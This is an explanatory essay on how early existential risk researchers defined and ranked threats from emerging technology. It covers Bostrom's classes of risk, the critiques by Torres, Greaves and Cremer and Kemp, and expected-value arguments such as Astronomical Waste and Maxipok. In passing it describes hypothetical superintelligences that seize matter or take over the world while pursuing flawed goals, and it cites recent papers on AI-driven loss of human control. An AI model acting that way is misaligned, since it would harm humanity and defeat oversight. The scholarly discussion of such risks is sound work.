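# How early existential risk researchers studied threats from emerging technology

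## What the first wave was and the problem it faced

Existential risk studies is the academic field concerned with events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. The field took shape in the early 2000s, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, named and defined it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The related term *global catastrophic risk* covers severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover.

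Most risk research relies on records of past events, such as house fires for insurers and cases of disease for epidemiologists. Bostrom and the other early researchers had almost no such records, because humanity had never been through an existential disaster and the disasters they feared most would come from technologies that did not yet exist. Their methods are best understood as attempts to work around this lack of data.

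### Three waves

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. The first, founding wave drew on transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and on total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. The second wave grew up after 2009 around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them became longtermists, who give priority to shaping the future because most people who will ever live may live then. The third wave brought in researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy, who care less about the ethics of the far future and more about how threats combine.

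Four features separate the waves: how researchers define their terms, what values motivate them, how they classify risks and which methods they use.

| Feature | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Loss of intelligent life or of its potential | Loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value | Looser; many researchers simply name outcomes such as extinction or collapse |
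| Values | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Doing the most good, usually on a longtermist view | Several ethical views, with more concern for present dangers |
| Classifications | By type of outcome and by main cause | By how neglected, tractable and important a problem is | By the systems a threat would break, how it would spread and why prevention would fail |
| Methods | Causal chains from trigger to catastrophe; reasoning from our own existence as observers | Expected-value calculation, Bayesian probability, expert surveys, simple models | Systems analysis; study of weaknesses in society as well as of the events that strike it |

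Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive groups and that no wave has replaced the one before. Many scholars have moved between waves without necessarily noticing a change in their own thinking. Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, founded the first wave, but Beard and Torres's account of the third includes his much later scheme of how new inventions might expose civilisation to ruin.

Torres is also a critic of the approach. The chapter cites Torres's argument that settling space could lead to catastrophe, whereas earlier researchers had hoped it would bring safety. Beard and Torres also argue that most people do not share the founders' transhumanist and utilitarian goals, and that this has narrowed what the researchers study and whom they can work with. These criticisms do not make the history wrong, but Beard and Torres chose the label "first wave" in hindsight, partly to distance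 themselves from what it describes.

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, uses a blunter name, the techno-utopian approach, for work that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. It nonetheless calls this approach the original one and "by far" the most influential in the field. Citation data give that claim some support. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open catalogue of research for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437, with yearly output rising from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They identify three works as the most prominent, based on citations and the catalogue's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan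 Ćirković, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

There are three reasons to discount that result somewhat. A search for two phrases favours the works that introduced them. Jehn and colleagues also suspect that later authors cite the founding texts mainly for their definitions, which is a weaker influence than adopting their methods. Finally, Kemp co-wrote the review, so it is not a fully independent check on what Cremer and Kemp wrote.

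### Where the founders came from

Scientists were warning of man-made extinction long before 2002. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some who had stayed in Chicago helped produce a report in June 1945 that foresaw a nuclear arms race and opposed a surprise attack on Japan. They later founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue appeared four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that radioactive contamination from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others added the threat of nuclear winter. These scientists passed on both their warnings and their method, which was to take one shock, such as a nuclear war,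 and trace its effects step by step to a catastrophe.

By the end of the century the list of possible shocks had grown. The philosopher John Leslie worked through many of them in *The End of the World* (1996), which also defended an argument that humanity's end may be nearer than people think. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long, worried magazine article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), that focused on genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules). Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Joy expected the newer technologies to need neither, so that individuals or small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Their products could also copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas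 a bomb explodes only once.

Bostrom knew both men's work, and in the paper's acknowledgments he thanks Leslie for comments and Joy for discussions. The paper's first audiences, though, were enthusiasts for the technologies it discussed. Bostrom presented an early version in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a post for the institute's website, he drew attention to the passages on destructive nanotechnology and wondered whether the text might become a Foresight white paper. In May he announced *Existential Risks* on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian circle of transhumanists formed in the 1980s, and mentioned plans to give the talk again at the Transvision conference in Berlin (Bostrom 2001). Similar worries reached a much wider public in 2003, when Martin Rees, Britain's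 Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* and gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century.

### The technologies they wanted and feared

Transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence would bring much longer lives, better minds and an end to scarcity, but each technology could also kill on a vast scale. The gene-editing techniques that might halt ageing could also help someone build a pathogen more dangerous than natural ones. Nanotechnology had great promise for medicine, but Bostrom thought that mature nanotechnology would also make it possible to build bacterium-sized machines that copied themselves and ate the biosphere. A superintelligent machine might solve humanity's worst problems or, given the wrong goal, destroy humanity while pursuing it.

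Joy proposed giving up some lines of research. Bostrom could not accept that because he counted any permanent loss of potential as an existential disaster, and a society that stops developing technology for good has already suffered such a loss. He concluded that there is no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology and some chance with it, even though technology now creates the greatest risks. The conclusion follows from this definition, but it gives no reason to run the risk to readers who think a lasting, contented, low-technology society would be no disaster.

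Bostrom also objected to bans on practical grounds, because some country or company will probably develop a technology anyway if it has large commercial value. He proposed influencing the order of invention instead, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, arrive before new biological weapons. This policy, which he called differential technological development, depends on someone knowing in advance which inventions are dangerous. Beard and Bronson trace many of the field's research centres to the same outlook. The centres' founders believed that humanity needed transformative technologies and had to find out how to develop them safely.

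Critics have been less generous. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, treats the turn to safety as a strategy for making transhumanism respectable while its supporters went on promoting the same technologies. Gleiberman cites a 2002 document in which James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement that it would win more support by focusing on safety and fairness. The document is good evidence of how some transhumanists thought about their public image, but Gleiberman's account fits the origin of Bostrom's paper less well. Bostrom presented the warning in the spring of 2001 to nanotechnology enthusiasts and Extropians, who already believed the technologies were worth having.

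### Why ordinary risk management fails

People manage most dangers by trial and error. After a plant explodes or an epidemic spreads, survivors work out what went wrong and change the rules. Bostrom listed Chernobyl, Bhopal, influenza and both world wars among the disasters that have shaped attitudes to risk in this way. Trial and error does not work for existential risks, because extinction leaves nobody to learn from it and any survivors of a permanent collapse could not undo the mistake. People therefore have to anticipate a new kind of threat and pay to prevent it before it has ever occurred.

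Bostrom gave further reasons for thinking that existing arrangements would fall short:

- Institutions, moral norms and security policies all grew out of experience with smaller disasters. People may also fear existential risks too little, simply because they have never seen one happen.
- Safety from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing, so markets tend to supply too little of it. One country's ban on a self-copying weapon also achieves little if another country carries on.
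- Future generations have a stake too. Counting their welfare multiplies the harm, by an amount that depends on how far one discounts benefits that lie far ahead.

The first of these problems, trial and error, led Bostrom to recommend that states be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a state that refuses to regulate a technology that would soon let almost anyone destroy the biosphere. He argued that they should not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself destroy the biosphere. This policy depends heavily on forecasts, and if the forecast is wrong, the coalition will have started a war over a threat that did not exist.

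The trial-and-error argument also has exceptions. Bostrom conceded in a note that smaller meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to end the species. People can learn something from laboratory accidents and nuclear near misses in the same way. But Bostrom saw no precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

### Probability without a record

Because there were no past cases of human extinction to count, Bostrom treated its probability as subjective, meaning a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence arrives. His paper's main example is the first atomic bomb test. Some of the scientists worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. Given what people knew at the time, there was some subjective probability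 of disaster, and people can only base decisions on what they know when they make them.

Bayes' rule determines how such a belief should change. Let H be a hypothesis and E a new piece of evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists think a planned experiment has a 1% chance of setting off a runaway reaction. They commission a safety calculation that raises an alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a true alarm is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the chance of a false one is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so P(E), the chance of any alarm, is 0.108. If the calculation raises an alarm, the physicists should raise their estimate of the danger to 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8%. If it doesn't, they should lower their estimate to about 0.1%.

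The rule determines how much evidence should change a belief, but not what the belief should be at the start. A colleague who began at 0.1% and heard the same alarm would end up at about 0.9%, roughly a ninth of the others' figure. In most sciences, such differences shrink as evidence accumulates. Researchers have very little evidence of that kind about existential risk, so their estimates can continue to depend mostly on their starting guesses. The rule allows any starting belief except exactly zero, which no amount of evidence could change. Beard and Torres discuss Bayesian probability under the second wave, when a whole community made a habit of thinking this way. But on the first page of the 2002 paper, Bostrom had already defined the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate".

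### Direct and indirect methods

Bostrom described two complementary ways of making such an estimate. In the direct method, a researcher assigns a probability to each specific way to fail, adds the probabilities up and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success. (The sum must not count the same failure twice. Two independent risks of 10% leave an 81% chance of escaping both, not the 80% that simple subtraction gives.) To assign the probabilities, the researcher has to answer questions about machines that nobody has built, such as how much harder it is to design a defence against self-copying nanomachines than to design the machines, whether governments could keep the technology under strict control for long, and whether superintelligence will arrive first.

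The indirect method avoids such guesses by starting from general facts about humanity's situation. Astronomers have seen no trace of other civilisations, which may mean that few last. Nobody could have observed a history in which humanity died out early, so our long survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom also counted the psychology of risk perception as part of the indirect method, because a known bias is a reason to correct estimates of any hazard.

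The direct method uses engineering studies of future machines and causal accounts of particular disasters, while the indirect method uses the doomsday and simulation arguments, which are based on our position as observers. Adding up individual risks omits any that nobody has thought of, and Bostrom could only cover this gap with an entry for "something unforeseen". An indirect argument can raise or lower the estimate of total risk, but it doesn't help identify which technology to worry about.

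## Defining a risk by the future that would be lost

Bostrom's direct method adds up the ways humanity could fail, so anyone who uses it must first decide what counts as failure. To do this, Bostrom and later writers relied on conceptual analysis, a standard method in philosophy. The philosopher proposes a definition and then looks for cases, real or imaginary, in which it seems to give the wrong answer. These cases may show that the definition is too broad, or that it is too narrow because it omits something that plainly belongs. The philosopher then repairs the definition or argues that its answer was right.

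Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. But humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction should count. It also wouldn't be a catastrophe if humans slowly evolved into a different species, or if Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably on other planets. The revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. That still leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild, and a dictatorship that permanently controls the whole world. Bostrom's definition covers both because it includes lost potential as well as annihilation.

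The method is limited because it tests definitions against people's judgements about cases, and people with different values can judge the same case differently. Much of the later argument about existential risk comes from such disagreements.

### Scope and intensity

Bostrom began in 2002 by sorting risks of every size on a grid according to their scope, which is the size of the group at risk, and their intensity, which is how badly each member would suffer. A risk is endurable if people could recover from the damage or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it would kill them or cripple them irreversibly, so that they could never live the life they aspire to.

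| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" therefore covers more than death. Bostrom counts a life sentence in prison as a terminal outcome for one person, and permanent enslavement as one for a people. Similarly, humanity could suffer a terminal disaster without going extinct.

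Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential either, although it might be terminal for the cities under attack. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but he also wrote that even the worst disasters of the past had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That claim is only plausible if the total includes everyone who will ever live.

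By 2008 Bostrom had added a further level of scope, "transgenerational", for events that affect all future generations. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, traces the change to the problem of ageing, which kills everyone and so looks both global and terminal, yet leaves the species intact. Torres objects that the longer scale mixes up how many people an event affects at one time with how long its effects last. For example, a survivable mutation in one person's reproductive cells affects a single person today and many descendants later. Torres would measure space and time separately and call a catastrophe existential if it is global, transgenerational and terminal. This classifies ageing sensibly, but it doesn't help anyone decide which losses are terminal.

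### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes by outcome. The definitions of three classes refer to posthumanity, a future condition in which people or their successors have far exceeded present human limits.

| Class | Outcome | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or through a deliberate act | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads before symptoms appear and then kills most of its victims |
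| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A world government uses advanced surveillance to stop technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A human mind running on a computer improves itself until it dominates the world and imposes its own preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value | A race to colonise space favours those who spend all their resources on further expansion |

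A crunch need not kill anyone. One of Bostrom's examples, technological arrest, has no villain and no accident in it: the transition to posthumanity simply proves too difficult. He nevertheless counts this stagnation as an existential disaster. By contrast, he does not count the death of a civilisation that has lasted until the universe runs out of usable energy, because that civilisation would have realised a good part of its potential. Bostrom is measuring the gap between what happens and what could have happened. (He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and shrieks likely enough to matter for planning.)

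Flawed superintelligence appears in two classes. In the bang, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over the world and pursues whatever faulty goals its makers gave it. The same programming mistake could lead to either result, so a researcher cannot use the scheme to assign a given technology to one class. Nuclear war could also fall into two classes, as a bang if it killed everyone or a crunch if the survivors never regained their technology.

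A superintelligence that destroys humanity is also hard to classify as a bang, which Bostrom defines as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. A superintelligence built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life, so if it outlives its makers, one could argue that no such extinction has occurred. Torres uses this gap to construct a counterexample. Someone copies a religious extremist's mind into a computer, where it multiplies, becomes far more intelligent than any human and destroys humanity. The copies then spread through space and live happily. Intelligent life has survived and fulfilled its potential, so this is not an existential disaster on Bostrom's wording, although he plainly regards such events as disasters. Torres also gives a counterexample to equating existential risk with human extinction, in which humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and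 kinder species, and *Homo sapiens* disappears without any harm done.

Torres's tentative solution is to define the threatened group as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both stories, but only for readers who care about the same successors as Torres. Greaves, writing from an impartial point of view, holds that it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced humanity as the dominant species.

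Bostrom wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thought that some would qualify on most reasonable views. He gave the example of the many people alive today who would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would have died before it came (unless medicine greatly extends life or many people have themselves frozen). Bostrom left this problem unsolved. He acknowledged that the bangs category also rests on a value judgement, that being alive is not worse than not existing.

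### Technological maturity

Bostrom revised the definition in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk was now one that threatened either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the drastic and permanent loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an ending that comes after a long and full history. The main definition now also included "desirable", which in 2002 had appeared only in the description of shrieks.

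Bostrom also replaced posthumanity with a new yardstick, technological maturity, by which he meant a lasting state in which a civilisation has close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp set out the revised classes in *Democratising Risk*:

- humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity;
- humanity survives but never reaches it, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or levels off;
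- humanity reaches it in an irredeemably flawed form;
- humanity reaches it but comes to ruin before realising its full potential.

These correspond roughly to bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The new standard is easier to describe without saying what posthuman life would be like. Transhumanism remained part of the theory, though. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. The theory also still needed an account of what is desirable, because a civilisation can reach technological maturity and still be irredeemably flawed, and no measure of productivity will reveal the flaw.

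### Potential and expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to repair a different weakness in the existing definitions, which they tested on two imaginary dictatorships. In one, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, then the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the takeover had done the worst of the damage long before. Bostrom's 2013 definition correctly classifies the takeover as the catastrophe.

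They then changed one detail by giving humanity a slight chance of escape, which makes the word "permanent" hard to apply. If people do escape, the loss was temporary, so it seems odd to have called the takeover an existential catastrophe. But people have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as to prevent the inescapable one, so it seems wrong to exclude it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord solved this by dropping the requirement of permanence. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units if people are free, 1 unit under the regime and nothing if humanity dies out at once. Before the takeover, people have a 90% chance of remaining free and a 10% chance of falling under the regime for good, so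 the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1. After the takeover, they have a 5% chance of regaining their freedom, so the expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95, a loss of about 93%. If the regime later closes off the last chance of escape, the expected value falls to 1, a further loss of about 83%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this counts as two existential catastrophes. If people escape instead, expected value rises sharply. They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, and the origin of life may have been an example.

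In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the term "potential" and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. "Humanity" here includes our descendants. Ord lists three ways to lose that potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" in a definition like this is expected value, which makes the two kinds of definition equivalent in theory. Greaves also considers two other readings. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing would destroy it, because almost no future becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending would leave the best future possible, and even after extinction a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. If potential instead means how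 well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes the disasters people fear most, such as a permanent dictatorship, because these are disasters in which humanity does not act well.

She also states the condition formally. Let V be the value of the future and E(V) its expected value. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C happens) > α × [E(V) − E(V if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once)]

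The bracket on the right is the whole expected value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of it that has to be lost. Greaves says that α might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. If people in the example above had a 30% chance of escape after the takeover, expected value would fall from 90.1 to 30.7, a loss of about 66%. That would be an existential catastrophe if α were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

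The words "if C happens" also need careful interpretation. Suppose nobody can ever overthrow the dictatorship, but only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out years later, their estimates of the future's value fall sharply, so a definition based on updating on the news would make the discovery itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only evidence of it. She gets this result with counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would follow if C happened while holding fixed whatever C does not cause. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe. This refined formula still doesn't specify which futures have a high V. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" simply as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world".

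### Whose idea of a good future?

When Cremer and Kemp first circulated their critique, *Democratising Risk*, in 2021, both worked in the field, Cremer at the institute where Cotton-Barratt and Ord had written their paper and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that all these definitions measure disaster by the loss of future value, and that in practice this means techno-utopian value.

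Cremer and Kemp's strongest example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Judged by technological maturity, this is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom's definition doesn't quite imply that they are, because two outcomes can both be "drastic" enough to qualify while one is far worse than the other. A total utilitarian, for example, would prefer a billion contented years to immediate extinction. But the definition also determines which dangers the field tries to prevent, and someone who admires the billion-year society will not want researchers to classify it as one of them.

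They also complain that nobody has said how much potential humanity must lose, how sure one must be that the loss is permanent, or how likely an event must be before it counts as an existential risk. Greaves accepts the vagueness about severity and thinks a good definition should reflect it, since the concept itself is vague. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the concept, but it is less help to two risk analysts who need to reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Permanence is even harder to judge because it requires forecasting the very long run, and Cremer and Kemp point out that forecasters struggle to predict GDP a year ahead. Requiring literal permanence also gives odd results since, as Torres notes, a collapse lasting a billion years would not qualify if civilisation recovered afterwards.

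Ord's definition is less openly partisan because it leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answer that the question cannot be postponed, because people need some idea of their potential before they can tell what threatens it. They concede that almost nobody would choose certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that this much agreement may be enough to start with. But they still find a particular view of the good life behind the neutral wording. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they say he never explains why a world without farming would have less potential. A total utilitarian could answer that such a world would support far fewer people, but that answer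 relies on a theory of value that the definition was supposed to leave open.

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys on how many people share these values. In a 2009 survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only part of that group. A 2007 survey collected responses from 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men, with a median age of 30 to 33. The figures support the claim that total utilitarianism is a minority view among philosophers and that organised transhumanists were a narrow group, but they are weak evidence about the general public. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody had asked a wider population whether it accepts the premises of transhumanism. They also mention psychological studies in which ordinary people showed some support for adding happy people to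 the future, although the answers depended on context. In these studies, lay intuitions about extinction also partly matched the experts' arguments, but this depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

Cremer and Kemp worry that one small group's values could shape decisions that affect everyone, though they do not claim that a view is false because few people hold it. They point out that scholars in this field also seek political influence, so defending philosophers' freedom to explore unpopular ideas does not resolve the concern. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risk, and a British think tank has passed leading scholars' advice to the government. A transhumanist adviser may see slower technological progress as a danger even when many of the people affected would be more worried by faster progress.

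### Studying extinction apart from its ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose to split the field's work into separate inquiries. Scientists would study what makes global catastrophes likely and what makes human extinction likely. Philosophers would study how good or bad extinction would be ("extinction ethics") and what makes one form of society better than another ("existential ethics"). Cremer and Kemp suggest that the philosophers might begin by describing dystopias that most theories of value reject, since that should be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

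Part of their reason is that the present vocabulary misleads people. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also recommended saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. Greaves similarly suggests keeping values in the definition of existential catastrophe, using it to pick out the events that matter most, and then letting scientists analyse those events in more neutral terms.

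The split has a drawback. Extinction is the only outcome in this literature with a purely descriptive definition, but studying extinction alone leaves out permanent dictatorship and collapse without recovery, which many people fear almost as much. Deciding how to act also requires value judgments. Cremer and Kemp accept that judging whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires some debate about what kind of society is worth having.

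Bostrom's openness about his values is a point in his favour, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. A reader who rejects transhumanism can see where it enters his definition and discount his conclusions accordingly. When a researcher writes only of "value" or "potential", the same assumptions may be present without the reader, or even the researcher, noticing them.

Another reply is that people don't have to be utilitarians or transhumanists to oppose extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects to it because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Others appeal to obligations between generations. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories give reasons to worry about extinction, but deny that these theories support giving overwhelming priority to the far future. The reply therefore justifies studying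 extinction, but it doesn't justify the wider category that Bostrom defined.

People disagree even about whether extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that it is less clearly bad on "person-affecting" views, on which the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, and on views that give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. Some writers think early extinction would be good because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves expects that people with such views would still want a concept of existential catastrophe and would apply it to a worldwide totalitarian takeover.

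Recent work on AI risk takes both approaches. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts Ord's definition and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, which involve widespread harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A peaceful, permanent halt in technological progress could happen without either, so this classification does not clearly cover the stagnation that Bostrom counted as an existential disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to Cremer and Kemp's proposal. It separates biological extinction from mass death, the collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control, and it treats the disappearance of the species and the loss of humanity's future potential as different claims. It still classes extinction as existential in the scenarios it examines, but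 it states the assumption that humanity's prospects would disappear with the species.

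## Ranking risks by expected value

Bostrom defined existential disasters by the value they destroy, which let him compare preventing them with other good works, such as curing disease or relieving poverty. He estimated how many people might one day live and multiplied that number by a small increase in the chance that they will. He concluded that preventing existential disasters takes priority by an enormous margin.

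### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with a different problem, the cost of slow progress. The stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses. If an advanced civilisation could turn that energy into happy lives, then every delay in settling space costs some of those lives. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, in three steps:

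1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. An average star could support about 10¹⁰ people (ten billion), which makes 10²³ people at any one time.
3. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay costs 10²³ lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs more than 10¹³ lives, or ten trillion.

Bostrom got a much larger number than this cautious estimate by supposing that minds could run on computers. He used an estimate from the technical literature that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second or less. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the whole supercluster. A century's delay would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, and a second's delay about 3 × 10²⁸,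 which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom wrote that only their huge size matters. He assumed that the future lives would be worth living and that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy. Total utilitarians accept these assumptions, though they are a minority even among philosophers. Bostrom added that one could also value friendship, character or beauty and reach the same result, if enough of the value adds up across people.

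He also assumed that a good counts the same whenever it occurs, although he thought the conclusion could still hold with some discounting of the future. It would fail under the constant annual discount that economists often apply to money. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 10⁻⁴⁴ of a life today, so 10³⁸ such lives would together count for less than one present life.

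### Safety before speed

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should focus on making technology safe rather than on developing it as fast as they can, because a delay would remove only a tiny part of a very long future, whereas an existential disaster would remove nearly all of it.

Suppose the future would last T years, with roughly the same value in each. A delay of d years loses the fraction d/T of that value. Raising the chance of survival by p gains the fraction p. The two balance when d = p × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so take T as one billion and p as one percentage point:

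d = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a ten-million-year delay in space colonization in exchange for one percentage point less existential risk. Since the delays that people can actually cause or prevent are more like years or decades, he concluded that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

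The result changes for people who think morality concerns only those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts short about six billion lives (the population in 2003) by an average of perhaps 40 years. Bostrom put that in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction a very important cause but not a dominant one. However, he thought some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe if medicine could halt ageing, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Present people would then have an enormous personal stake in humanity's survival, but also a reason to hurry, because they would need to be alive when the technology arrived. On this view, they would still face the trade-off between safety and speed that Bostrom had resolved for total utilitarians.

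### Maxipok

Bostrom had already turned the priority into a rule in his 2002 paper. The rule, which he called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. It differs from maximin, a well-known rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to pick the option whose worst case is least bad. No option rules out extinction completely, since a collapse of the vacuum that began in a distant galaxy could arrive at any moment. The worst case is therefore always extinction, so Bostrom argued that maximin favours whichever option is most enjoyable if the end is near. Someone following Maxipok considers how likely the disaster is under each option, and so has a reason to make it less likely.

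He described the rule as "at best" a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims besides preventing a terminal disaster. He thought it was useful for correcting a bias in charity. Existential risks cause no suffering today, so donors get little emotional satisfaction from reducing them and tend to give elsewhere.

### Pricing an asteroid defence

Neither Maxipok nor the astronomical numbers give the price of any actual project. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, supplied one for defence against asteroids, using the cost-effectiveness methods of health economics. Jason Matheny assumed that an extinction-level impact has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the next century, and that a system costing $20 billion would halve it. He also assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with a population of ten billion. The calculation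 runs as follows:

- Life-years at stake: 10¹⁰ people × 1.6 × 10⁶ years = 1.6 × 10¹⁶
- Reduction in risk: half of one in a million = 5 × 10⁻⁷
- Expected life-years saved: 1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 8 × 10⁹
- Cost per life-year: $20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50

Matheny estimated that an asteroid defence system would save a life-year for $4,000 even if humanity were certain to die out in a thousand years. American health programmes often spend more than $100,000 to do the same. His estimate did not assume computer minds or the settlement of other galaxies, and asteroid strikes are among the few existential risks with a physical record from which to estimate a rate. However, most of the benefit depends on how long humanity will last, which is a guess.

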